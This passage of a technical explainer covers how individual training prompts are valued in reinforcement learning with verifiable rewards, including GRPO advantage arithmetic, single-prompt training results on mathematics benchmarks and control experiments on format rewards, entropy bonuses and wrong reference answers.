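# Valuing individual training prompts in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

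## What does it mean to put a value on a training prompt?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program checks the answer, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. The method suits mathematics, where the program can compare the final answer with a stored one, and programming, where it can run tests. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback used a reward model, a second network that estimates how good a response is. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a verification function.

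A training set for RLVR is a list of prompts, usually thousands, each consisting of a problem and the reference answer that the checker needs. The value of a single prompt became an active research question in 2025, when Wang, Yang and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* that one well-chosen prompt could improve a small mathematics model about as much as 1,209 prompts did. Many methods now score prompts by their expected usefulness and train mostly on the highest-scoring ones. Most of the public evidence comes from mathematics and from models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

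### One training step

Most RLVR experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The original version scored responses with a learned reward model; in RLVR the checker does that job. One step runs in this order:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of G complete responses, or rollouts. They differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to its own probabilities.
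3. The checker gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The trainer turns each reward into an advantage: the reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
5. The trainer adjusts the model's parameters. Tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less so, and every token in a rollout carries the same advantage.

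The next step starts from the adjusted model. Practical versions also limit how far one step can shift the probabilities, and many add a penalty (the KL penalty) for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for a prompt and gets two right. The mean reward, which is also the solve rate in this group, is 2/8 = 0.25. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards as √(k(G−k))/G, where G is the number of rollouts and k is the number that are correct. For this group, it is √(2×6)/8 = 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding. Some trainers give wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0, but the advantages are the same,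 because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change.

The same arithmetic for other groups of eight:

| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
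| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A correct answer gets a larger advantage when it is rare. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) accordingly lists as a bias of GRPO that dividing by the standard deviation favours questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. This is true of a single rollout's advantage but not of the group's total update. Bay and Yearick prove that this update equals the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between two averages, the average direction that would make the correct rollouts more probable minus the average direction for the wrong ones. In the example, the two correct rollouts have a total weight of 2 × 1.73/8 and the six wrong ones 6 × 0.58/8, both of which equal the standard deviation of 0.433. A single success in eight therefore has a large advantage, but its group's multiplier is only 0.331, compared with 0.5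 for an even split.

The proof covers the first update after sampling and leaves out the limits and penalties mentioned above. The size of the update also depends on both the standard deviation and the length of the contrast, which varies from prompt to prompt.

### Groups that carry no signal

If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every reward minus the mean is 0. The formula then divides zero by zero, and trainers treat the result as an advantage of zero. The model learns nothing from the answers in such a zero-signal group. If the trainer uses a KL penalty or a bonus for varied output, it still acts on these rollouts, but neither depends on whether the answers were correct.

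Zero-signal groups also make the update noisier, because fewer prompts in the batch contribute to it. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, therefore discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups.

A discarded prompt may still be useful, because the next group sampled for it may contain both correct and incorrect rollouts. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G rollouts gives no signal with probability pᴳ + (1−p)ᴳ. With groups of eight, this probability is about 10% for a prompt with a solve rate of 25%, and 66% for one with a solve rate of 5%. Doubling the group to sixteen rollouts lowers the latter figure only to 44%. Only a prompt that the model always or never solves gives no signal at any group size, and this may change when the model changes.

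### How a prompt differs from a supervised example

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from examples that each contain a question and a written response, and training raises the probability of that exact response. The dataset therefore contains the text the model learns from. An RLVR prompt contains only a question and a short reference answer, often a single number. The model writes the reasoning itself, and training then reinforces or suppresses what it wrote. *DeepSeekMath* states the difference formally. In supervised fine-tuning, the questions and responses both come from a fixed dataset, and every response has weight 1. GRPO takes only the questions from the dataset. The current model generates the responses, and the rewards determine the weight and sign of each.

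The learning material therefore changes while the prompt stays the same. A prompt with two correct rollouts in eight may have eight in eight about a hundred steps later, which reduces the standard deviation of its rewards from 0.433 to zero. Even at a constant solve rate, the rollouts may be short at one point in training and full of self-corrections at another. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *DataFlex-RL*, a platform for comparing ways of choosing RLVR data, that a usefulness score is therefore partly a product of the training it is supposed to guide.

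Data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much each training item contributed to a trained model's behaviour. Existing methods assume a fixed dataset, which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not have. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, describe a circular dependency in which earlier data shape the model and the model then produces the later data. Removing one prompt therefore somewhat changes the rollouts the model later writes for all the others.

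A prompt's value depends on the model, the point in training, the other prompts in the set and the algorithm. For example, Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation, multiplies the contrast by the variance p(1−p) rather than by its square root. For contrasts of equal length, a group with one correct rollout in eight pushes the model 44% as hard as an evenly split group under Dr. GRPO, and 66% as hard under GRPO.

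### Four meanings of value

Researchers use "value" for at least four quantities. To define them, let M(S) be a measured outcome, such as accuracy on a set of test problems, after training on the set of prompts S. Let D be the full training set and M(∅) the outcome for the model before RLVR.

**The gain from training on the prompt alone** is M({i}) − M(∅) for prompt i. Wang and colleagues measure it with single-prompt training, which requires a separate training run for each prompt. They fill a batch of 128 with copies of the prompt and sample eight rollouts per copy, so each step includes 1,024 attempts at the same problem.

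**The loss from removing the prompt**, or leave-one-out effect, is M(D) − M(D without i). *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control* (2025) uses this formula for recorded trajectories in control tasks. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, apply the idea to training in which the model keeps generating its own data, though they subtract in the opposite order. They work with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and value a smaller unit than a prompt, namely a single use of a single sample in one update. Removing that use changes the update, so every later update starts from different parameters, and the changed model also samples different data from then on. Removing a whole prompt has both effects each time the prompt would have come up. Measuring the result takes a second training run, and in practice several, because two runs on identical data also differ by chance.

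The Shapley value, an idea from game theory that the trajectory paper also uses, averages an item's contribution over every possible order of adding items to the training set. The gain from the prompt alone is its contribution when it comes first, and the leave-one-out effect is its contribution when it comes last. The exact average is impractical to compute for a real training set because the number of subsets doubles with every item.

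**The estimated effect of one update** can be computed without retraining. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which a small change would most improve some objective. If the trainer takes a small step along a training prompt's gradient, performance on a test question changes by roughly the step size times the inner product of the two gradients (multiply them entry by entry and add up). The step helps on the test question if the product is positive and hurts if it is negative. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's influence this way. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) breaks the effect of a single rollout into two factors: the similarity between the gradients, and the advantage, which sets the size of the step and whether it makes the rollout more or less likely.

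In practice, Zhu and colleagues reuse rollouts that the starting model generated before training, because generating fresh ones for every candidate prompt would take too much compute. They also divide out the lengths of the gradients and keep only the angle between them, so that response length and solve rate do not distort the comparison. This discards the information in the multiplier 0.433, so the resulting number reflects the direction in which a prompt pushes the model but not how strongly.

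**A predictive score** is any number used to rank prompts by one of these effects without measuring the effect itself. It may be as simple as the distance of the solve rate from one half, or it may use the record of an earlier training run. *GradAlign* (2026) ranks candidate prompts by how closely their gradients align with the gradient of a small validation set and trains on the top fraction. A number like this estimates a prompt's effect on the next update, and it also becomes a predictive score when someone uses it to forecast the outcome of many updates. It then has to be judged by whether the top-ranked prompts produce larger gains.

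The four may disagree. For example, a prompt with a near-duplicate in the training set may bring a large gain when it is the only prompt trained on, yet removing it from the full set may not reduce performance.

### Value for a capability and value for a disposition

All four definitions leave open what M measures. It may be a capability, which is something the model can do, or a disposition, which is a tendency in how it behaves across many situations. A worksheet can be valuable because it teaches a pupil long division, a capability, or because it builds the habit of checking answers in geography as well as arithmetic, a disposition. It may do one without the other.

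For a language model, accuracy on unseen problems measures a capability, while the share of responses in which the model rechecks its work or admits that it does not know measures a disposition. Hu and colleagues' method can similarly trace either an agent's total reward or its inclination to take a particular action in a given situation. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) applies attribution directly to a behaviour. He trains a model to respond to one nonsense word with another, then measures this habit as the share of 20 held-out test prompts that draw the response.

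RLVR rewards only the final answer, so it acts on a disposition indirectly, through the differences between correct and wrong rollouts. Suppose that in the earlier group, with two correct rollouts in eight, both correct rollouts and one wrong one include a recheck. The advantages of the rechecking rollouts add up to 1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58 ≈ 2.89, and the update will tend to strengthen rechecking. If instead three wrong rollouts and neither correct one include a recheck, the sum is −1.73, and the update will tend to weaken it. The prompt, solve rate and standard deviation are the same in both cases, so a score that uses only the right-or-wrong marks is the same too.

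## How much can training on one prompt achieve?

Wang and colleagues drew 1,209 problems at random from DeepScaleR, a public collection of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, in separate runs of up to 2,000 steps. One run used all 1,209 problems, while others used only copies of a single problem. Everything else stayed the same.

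They tested the models on six sets of problems. MATH500 contains 500 problems from high-school competitions. Two sets come from different years of the AIME, an American competition, and have 30 problems each. The other three are 40 problems from one year of the easier AMC, 675 olympiad problems, and 272 undergraduate problems in science and mathematics. The six-benchmark average gives each set the same weight, so the 30 problems from one AIME count as much as the 675 from olympiads.

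| Training data | Prompts | MATH500 (%) | Six-benchmark average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Circle problem (π₁₃) | 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Wind problem (π₁) | 1 | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Both problems | 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| Whole pool | 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Training on one prompt therefore doubled this model's accuracy, matching the result of training on the whole pool. A run on a different, larger set, the MATH dataset's 7,500 training problems, reached an average of 36.7%.

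Both prompts are ordinary math problems. The circle problem is to find the circle through three given points, and then the coefficient m of a line that cuts a chord of length 4 from that circle. The answer is 4/3, and the untrained model finds it in 21.9% of attempts. The wind problem is to find the wind speed, given that the pressure on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. The untrained model usually gets through every step except the last, which is to take the cube root of 2048. That root is 12.70, and the model answers 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of attempts. It gives the dataset's reference answer, 12.8, in only 6.3%.

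A model can hardly learn much new mathematics from one school problem that it can already nearly solve. Wang and colleagues infer that the model already had most of the ability before training and that the single prompt was enough to bring it out.

### How much the choice of prompt matters

Wang and colleagues trained on each of fourteen prompts separately. They took the prompts from the top, middle and bottom of a ranking of the pool by historical variance score, which measures how much a prompt's solve rate varied during an earlier run. The table gives the best MATH500 score at any point in each run, which is why the first two entries are slightly higher than the figures above.

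| Topic of the prompt | Rank in the pool | Best MATH500 (%) | Step of best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry (circle problem) | 13 | 74.4 | 1,940 |
| Algebra (wind problem) | 1 | 74.0 | 1,860 |
| Precalculus | 1,209 | 72.2 | 1,140 |
| Precalculus | 605 | 71.8 | 1,040 |
| Geometry | 1,201 | 71.4 | 940 |
| Number theory | 2 | 70.6 | 220 |
| Counting and probability | 17 | 67.2 | 220 |
| Algebra | 16 | 67.0 | 600 |
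| Number theory | 4 | 65.6 | 80 |
| Number theory | 606 | 64.4 | 460 |
| Intermediate algebra | 7 | 64.0 | 580 |
| Number theory | 11 | 64.0 | 20 |
| Geometry (wrong reference answer) | 1,207 | 54.0 | 100 |
| Counting and probability (too hard) | 1,208 | 45.0 | 240 |
| *Whole pool* | – | 75.2 | 1,160 |
| *No training* | – | 36.0 | 0 |

Twelve of the fourteen prompts raised the score by 28 to 38 percentage points. The median score of these twelve is 68.9%, a gain of about 33 points, so most of the improvement came with almost any prompt the model could sometimes solve. The best and worst of the twelve differ by about 10 points. This is a large gap in a field where papers often report gains of one or two points, but it is much smaller than the gain of at least 28 points that all twelve produced.

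The two weakest prompts are the ones on which the model almost never earns a reward. The first is a paper-folding problem whose reference answer is wrong (4/5 instead of 2/3), and the second is a probability problem that is too hard for the model. Nearly all of their rollout groups are zero-signal. Training on the first still raised MATH500 accuracy by 18 points, and training on the second raised it by 9. Rewards for correct answers cannot explain these gains, so the next section examines other parts of the training that might.

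The better prompts also tended to take longer to reach their best score. Of the six that passed 70%, five peaked after step 900, while all six between 64% and 68% had peaked by step 600. Some prompts may stay useful for longer, or a run that lasts longer without collapsing may just have more chances to produce a high score. The table is consistent with both explanations.

### Gains after the model has learned the prompt

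In the runs on the wind problem and the circle problem, accuracy on the single training prompt approached 100% before step 100, but test accuracy kept rising. The six-benchmark average improved by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 in the wind run, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 in the circle run, more than half of that run's total gain. Wang and colleagues call this continued improvement post-saturation generalization. They did not see it with the full pool, where test accuracy stopped improving at around step 1,000 although the model had still not mastered its training problems after 2,000 steps.

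This looks odd because a group with eight correct rollouts carries no signal. Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy on the prompt stays slightly below 100%. The trainer adds a small bonus for varied output, so the model keeps producing new versions of the solution, and a few of them fail. If the solve rate is 99.5%, about 4% of groups of eight contain at least one failure, or about five of the 128 groups in a batch. Only those few groups still train the model against its errors. Consistent with this explanation, the policy gradient in the wind run did not fall to zero after step 100, and a run without the bonus improved little beyond step 150.

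Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a solved prompt helps on other problems because the prompt acts as a check on exploration. The bonus encourages the model to vary its reasoning, and training on the prompt penalises variations that lead to a wrong answer, so the reasoning that remains is varied but sound. They present this as a hypothesis and leave a rigorous analysis to later work. It would also explain why a prompt that takes several steps of reasoning might be better for training than a one-line calculation, since it gives the model more to vary.

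Overfitting eventually makes the model's answers to the training prompt degenerate, but unusually, its answers to test problems stay readable. The degeneration begins after about 1,400 steps on the wind problem and 1,800 on the circle problem. By step 1,860 of the wind run, the model's answers to the training prompt mix the correct calculation with long stretches of gibberish in several languages and fragments of computer code. At the same step, the model scores 74% on MATH500. In one test answer, it solves a cubic equation by listing the possible rational roots, a strategy it had not used on that problem at step 1,300.

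The checker grades only the final answer, so the model loses no reward for surrounding a correct calculation with nonsense. Only a light KL penalty restrains the nonsense. The damage stayed confined to the training prompt for hundreds of steps, which is harder to explain. The model's answers to its training data would therefore have given a badly misleading picture of how it behaved elsewhere.

### Other models

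Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with five more models, using the wind problem as the single prompt each time. The last column of the table is the gain from that prompt divided by the gain from the whole pool.

| Model | Before training (%) | One prompt (%) | Whole pool (%) | Share of the pool's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
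| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 58% |

Training on one prompt comes close to training on the whole pool only for the two models at the top. Both specialise in mathematics, and neither has been further tuned to act as an assistant. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on four prompts closed most of the remaining gap, reaching 42.5%.

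For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, the shares mean little because RLVR barely helped. Training on the whole pool added 2.3 points, and training on the wind and circle problems together added 3.5. Training was also unstable, and in almost all runs performance began to decline before step 200.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already learned to write long solutions from those of a much stronger model. For this model, one prompt fell short by almost 5 points. Performance with one prompt declined after about 100 steps, while runs with four and sixteen prompts kept improving for longer and reached 46.8% and 47.9%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the general counterpart of the mathematics model, showed a similar pattern, scoring 15.0% with one prompt and 21.0% with sixteen. Part of the shortfall may be due to the choice of prompt. Wang and colleagues picked the wind problem based on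 how Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had learned, and another prompt might have suited these models better.

The algorithm seems to matter less than the model. With PPO instead of GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.8% after training on the wind problem and 35.4% after training on the pool.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested single-prompt training on tasks that suited its models to different degrees, and found that it worked only where the model was already good at that kind of task. In the puzzle experiments, where this was not the case, two models quickly learned the puzzle they trained on, provided that they had solved it at least occasionally at the start. They also improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on puzzles of other types. The broad gains that Wang and colleagues found in mathematics therefore seem to depend on what the model has learned before, and are not a general property of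 single-prompt training.

### Transfer to other topics and subjects

Within mathematics, the gains extend beyond the topic of the training prompt. After training on the circle problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 37.1% to 89.5% on MATH500's algebra problems and from 24.2% to 83.9% on its number theory problems. Training on the whole pool gave 91.9% and 85.5%.

Training on a prompt does not seem to help especially with that prompt's own topic. The four number-theory prompts led to number-theory scores between 58.1% and 77.4%, all lower than those from the wind problem (79.0%), the circle problem (83.9%) and one of the precalculus prompts (82.3%). MATH500 contains only about 60 number-theory problems, so differences of a few points are not reliable. But if the prompts had mainly taught the methods needed to solve them, the number-theory prompts should have had an advantage large enough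 to see.

Outside mathematics, Wang and colleagues used ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams with an easy and a hard part.

| Training data | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 30.2 |
| Wind problem | 52.0 | 32.2 |
| Circle problem | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| Whole pool | 42.2 | 29.9 |
| MATH training set | 51.6 | 32.8 |

The 7.8-point gain on the easy questions is reliable because the test has over 2,000 of them. Most of the hard questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%; the model started slightly above that and improved slightly. More surprisingly, training on the pool lowered accuracy on the easy questions by almost 6 points. So even when training on one prompt matches training on the pool in mathematics, it may change the model differently.

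In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model, on a single prompt in each run. They used 128 copies of the prompt with sixteen rollouts each, stopped after 140 steps, and tested the model on questions from mathematics, the natural sciences, engineering, computer science and other fields. Seven of the training prompts were existing mathematics problems from different topics. They also had language models write new prompts that combine several subjects, and chose those that required the most mathematical skills. The most successful prompt was a question about how many photons of violet light would supply the energy to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA.

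| Training data | Mathematics (%) | Physics (%) | Biology (%) | Average of eight fields (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| None, but with an algebra problem as an example in the input | 21.4 | 10.9 | 38.7 | 19.4 |
| MATH dataset (about 8,000 prompts) | 37.2 | 12.8 | 31.4 | 19.5 |
| Selected subset of MATH (1,389 prompts) | 38.0 | 11.6 | 48.3 | 25.0 |
| One geometry prompt | 15.5 | 9.9 | 55.1 | 23.8 |
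| One prealgebra prompt | 38.0 | 17.4 | 51.7 | 29.2 |
| The DNA prompt | 38.3 | 20.6 | 54.2 | 30.8 |

On average, six of the seven mathematics prompts beat both large training sets, and the DNA prompt beat them all. In mathematics, the best single prompts and the selected subset performed about equally well. The geometry prompt was an exception, as training on it made the model worse at mathematics than it had been without training, but better at biology than any other prompt in the comparison did.

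There are two reasons for caution. First, the large training sets contain only mathematics, so the comparison shows that thousands of mathematics problems prepare a model poorly for biology, not that one prompt can replace a large set of biology or physics problems. Second, the starting scores are suspiciously low. An accuracy of 5.1% in biology suggests that the untrained model often failed to give a usable answer, so the score may understate its knowledge. Including an algebra problem as an example in the input raised this accuracy to 38.7% without any training. Averaged over the eight fields, the example raised accuracy as much as RLVR on the whole of MATH.

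Li and colleagues attribute the strength of the DNA prompt to the range of skills it requires, but they acknowledge as a limitation that they tested only a few prompts. The prompt's reference answer is 2, but with the constants stated in the problem, the bonds need the energy of 2.005 photons, so at least 3 photons are required. The prompt still worked well, as did the wind problem, whose reference answer is also slightly off.

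### How firm are the figures?

The increase from 36.0% to 73.6% is far too large to be due to chance. The near-tie between training on one prompt and training on 1,209 is less certain, because the averages differ by 0.2 points and several features of the design can shift the results by more than that.

Wang and colleagues saved a copy of the model, or checkpoint, every 20 steps and reported the one with the best average on the same six benchmarks they used to compare the runs. A 2,000-step run produces a hundred checkpoints, and because their scores are noisy, the best score is likely to overstate the model's accuracy. This favours all trained models over the untrained one, and long, stable runs over short ones. The selection rule alone changes the pool run's MATH500 score, from 73.6% at the checkpoint with the best average to 75.2% at the checkpoint with the best MATH500 score. The ARC results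 are less affected because ARC was not used to choose the checkpoints.

Other sources of noise are at least as large. With 500 problems, a score of about 73% has a standard error of 2 points from the selection of problems alone, although this partly cancels out when two models are compared on the same problems. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.6% as downloaded and 19.6% after the training software had saved it in a different numerical format. Wang and colleagues state the random seed they used for evaluation, but not how many times they repeated each training run, and their tables give one figure per setting. We therefore don't know how much a second run on the circle problem would differ from the first, or whether many of the differences between individual prompts would persist. A gap as large as that between 74.4% and 64.0% is probably real, but the differences between 71.4%,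 71.8% and 72.2% are too small to justify ranking those prompts.

The "one training example" was also chosen using information from other problems. To find the wind problem, Wang and colleagues first trained the model for 500 steps on the entire pool and recorded how its solve rates changed. The circle problem then stood out among the candidates they tried. Someone with only one problem would not have had this information. But a large gain does not depend on a lucky choice of problem. The wind problem was simply first in the ranking, and training on it alone came within a point of training on the whole pool. Prompts from the very bottom of the ranking also did well.

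The method doesn't save computation either. At 1,024 rollouts per step, the circle run used about two million attempts at a single problem. In a pool run of the same length, each problem would come up about 210 times and receive around 1,700 attempts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that single-prompt training may need more computation than ordinary RLVR. It does need fewer problems and reference answers, but these are easy to obtain in mathematics.

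Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in an outside test, reported in *Beyond Variance*. As a baseline for their own selection method, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the two prompts with the highest historical variance, the wind problem and a number-theory problem about common divisors. The figures are single-attempt accuracy.

| Test | No training (%) | Two prompts (%) | Whole pool (%) |
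|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 45.8 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 34.5 | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 |

Training on two prompts again produced a large gain on MATH500, about 70% of the gain from training on the pool. On the harder AMC, the gain was less than half of the pool's, and on the AIME the two prompts did not help. Wang and colleagues had found that training on the wind and circle problems together raised the same model's MATH500 score to 79.2%, slightly above the 78.6% it reached with the pool.

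The gap between the two studies narrows when the model can try each problem many times. With 64 attempts, Pang and colleagues' two-prompt model solved 95.4% of MATH500 at least once, compared with 93.1% for the model trained on the pool. But the untrained model already solved 94.3%, which left little room for improvement by that measure.

The disagreement about single attempts could have several causes. Pang and colleagues sampled sixteen rollouts per update for at most 500 updates, or 8,000 rollouts, while Wang and colleagues trained their 7B model for up to 1,000 steps, on as many as a million rollouts. Pang and colleagues also trained every model for the full number of steps instead of stopping early, and used the divisor problem where Wang and colleagues used the circle problem. The choice of problem probably matters least, because Wang and colleagues had trained the 1.5B model on the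 wind and divisor problems together and reached 72.8% on MATH500, not far below the pool's 75.2%. If so, most of the shortfall comes from the much smaller number of rollouts or from how checkpoints were chosen. Repeating the experiment on the 7B model with the larger budget and a checkpoint fixed in advance would tell these two causes apart.

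## Where does the gain from one prompt come from?

Training on the wind problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 72.8% on MATH500, but little of that gain can come from learning about wind pressure. During training, the model also practises finishing a solution and stating an answer, a small entropy bonus makes its wording more varied, and the instructions around the problem specify what kind of text to write. Wang and colleagues tested several of these influences separately on the same model.

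| Treatment | MATH500 (%) | Six-benchmark average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| No training, wind problem as an example in the input | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Entropy bonus only, 20 steps | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| Format reward, whole pool | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| Format reward, wind problem | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Correctness reward, last step of the wind problem | 65.4 | 30.0 |
| Correctness reward, wind problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
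| Correctness reward, whole pool | 73.6 | 35.9 |

### Rewarding any readable answer

The instructions ask the model to put its final answer inside the typesetting command \boxed{}. For the format-reward control, Wang and colleagues gave a rollout a reward of 1 whenever the checker could read a final answer from it, right or wrong. Training on the wind problem with this reward raised MATH500 accuracy by 29.4 points to 65.4%, about 80% of the 36.8-point gain from the correctness reward. The six-benchmark average rose by 11.6 points, two thirds of the 17.4-point gain with the correctness reward.

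The proportions are similar for the whole pool, at 77% and 61%, so training on the pool shares this weakness with single-prompt training. The correctness reward adds 5.8 points to the average on top of the format reward for the wind problem, and 7.2 for the pool. One prompt therefore still provides about four fifths of the pool's additional gain, but these gains are small enough for noise to matter.

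The control also changes how to interpret the differences between the fourteen prompts. Four of the twelve productive ones raised the model's MATH500 score to between 64.0% and 65.6%, about as high as the format reward did. The circle problem raised it to 74.4%. A good prompt therefore raises the score about nine points more than a mediocre one, which is roughly all that rewarding correct answers adds beyond the format reward on this test.

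"Format" only loosely describes what the control measures. If the untrained model had been leaving correct answers outside the box, a more lenient grader would have given it a higher score. Wang and colleagues had QwQ-32B, a larger language model, look for the correct answer anywhere in the response. The untrained model scored 35.8% this way, compared with 36.0% from the automatic checker, so the responses marked wrong mostly didn't contain the correct answer. About 40% of the untrained model's responses to MATH500 end in repetition, and about 40% contain no box. The model probably got stuck on many problems before it reached an answer.

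By step 60 of the wind run, 97% of responses contained a boxed answer and accuracy had reached 69.8%, which accounted for almost nine tenths of the eventual gain. Accuracy rose another four points by step 1,860 while the share of boxed answers fell slightly, so those last points must have come from something other than boxing more answers.

Finishing more solutions may not explain the whole effect of the format reward either. Assuming all correct answers were boxed, the share of boxed responses that were correct rose from 60% in the untrained model to 68% after format-reward training. The reasoning apparently improved even though the reward did not depend on correctness. Experiments on the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, described below, suggest one way this can happen.

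### Training with no reward at all

Wang and colleagues also removed the reward and trained with only the entropy bonus. After 20 steps the model scored 63.4% on MATH500. Longer training reduced its accuracy to zero because the bonus kept making the output more random. Training with only the bonus also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 6 points after four steps and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's by 7 points after ten. Wang and colleagues suspect that these gains, too, come from better format, but leave the analysis to later work. A little extra randomness could plausibly help a model break out of a loop of repeated text.

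The bonus acts even on zero-signal groups, so it may explain why the two prompts that almost never earned a reward still helped. It remains unclear why these runs stopped so far short of 63.4%.

The gains from these controls overlap, so they cannot simply be added. At the best MATH500 checkpoint of each run, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 71.8% with the correctness reward without the bonus, to 63.4% with the bonus alone, and to 75.6% with both. The separate gains of 32 and 24 points combined to 36, not 56, because both treatments repair much of the same fault. The 80% figure for format therefore describes how far the format reward gets by itself. It does not mean that the correctness reward contributes only 20% when a run uses it from the start.

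### Using the prompt without training on it

A prompt can also help as an example in the input. Wang and colleagues put the wind problem and a solution the model had written in front of each test question, without changing the parameters. Accuracy on MATH500 rose to 59.0% for the 1.5B model and from 51.0% to 75.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training the larger model on the problem raised its accuracy to 79.2%, so the example alone gave 87% of that gain. Training was still better on average across six benchmarks, at 40.2% against 37.4%, but the untrained model with the example did better on three of them.

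The choice of example matters here as well. Four examples from the Qwen team's evaluation software brought the 7B model only to 59.2%, and the first of them alone brought it to 54.0%. The wind problem may work better partly because the model had written the accompanying solution in its own style.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who criticise the baselines in this line of research, argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, it should at least beat putting a few examples in the input, which requires no training. Single-prompt training clearly does better than putting the example in the input on the 1.5B model, by 9.5 points on average, and narrowly does better on the 7B model.

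Even the baseline score without examples varies with the instructions. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post, reports that an instruction unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 19.4 points over the standard instructions. A model's score before this training therefore partly measures how well the evaluator's instructions happen to suit it, which makes any measured gain from training uncertain too.

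### The problem cut down to its last step

The wind problem ends in one hard calculation, but that calculation alone does not explain the gain. Training only on "Calculate the cube root of 2048" helped less than training on the wind problem. It gave 65.4% on MATH500 and 30.0% on average, less than one point above the format reward on the full problem.

The full problem requires the model to set up a formula, find a constant from one set of values and apply it to another. The result fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis about varied reasoning. The experiment compares only one pair of prompts, so it cannot separate the effect of the chain's length from that of the wording, the physics or anything else removed with the first steps. It still shows that the difficulty of the step where the model fails is a poor predictor of the gain from training on the prompt.

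### What happens when the reference answer is wrong

Wang and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model on the wind problem with four different reference answers: the dataset's slightly inaccurate 12.8, the correct 12.7, and two plainly wrong ones. They again took the best checkpoint for each test.

| Reference answer | How the untrained model relates to it | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
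| 12.8 | Gives it in 6.3% of samples | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| 12.7 | Gives it in 57.8% of samples | 73.4 | 17.9 |
| 4 | Gives it sometimes | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| A large arbitrary number | Cannot guess it | 64.4 | 9.6 |

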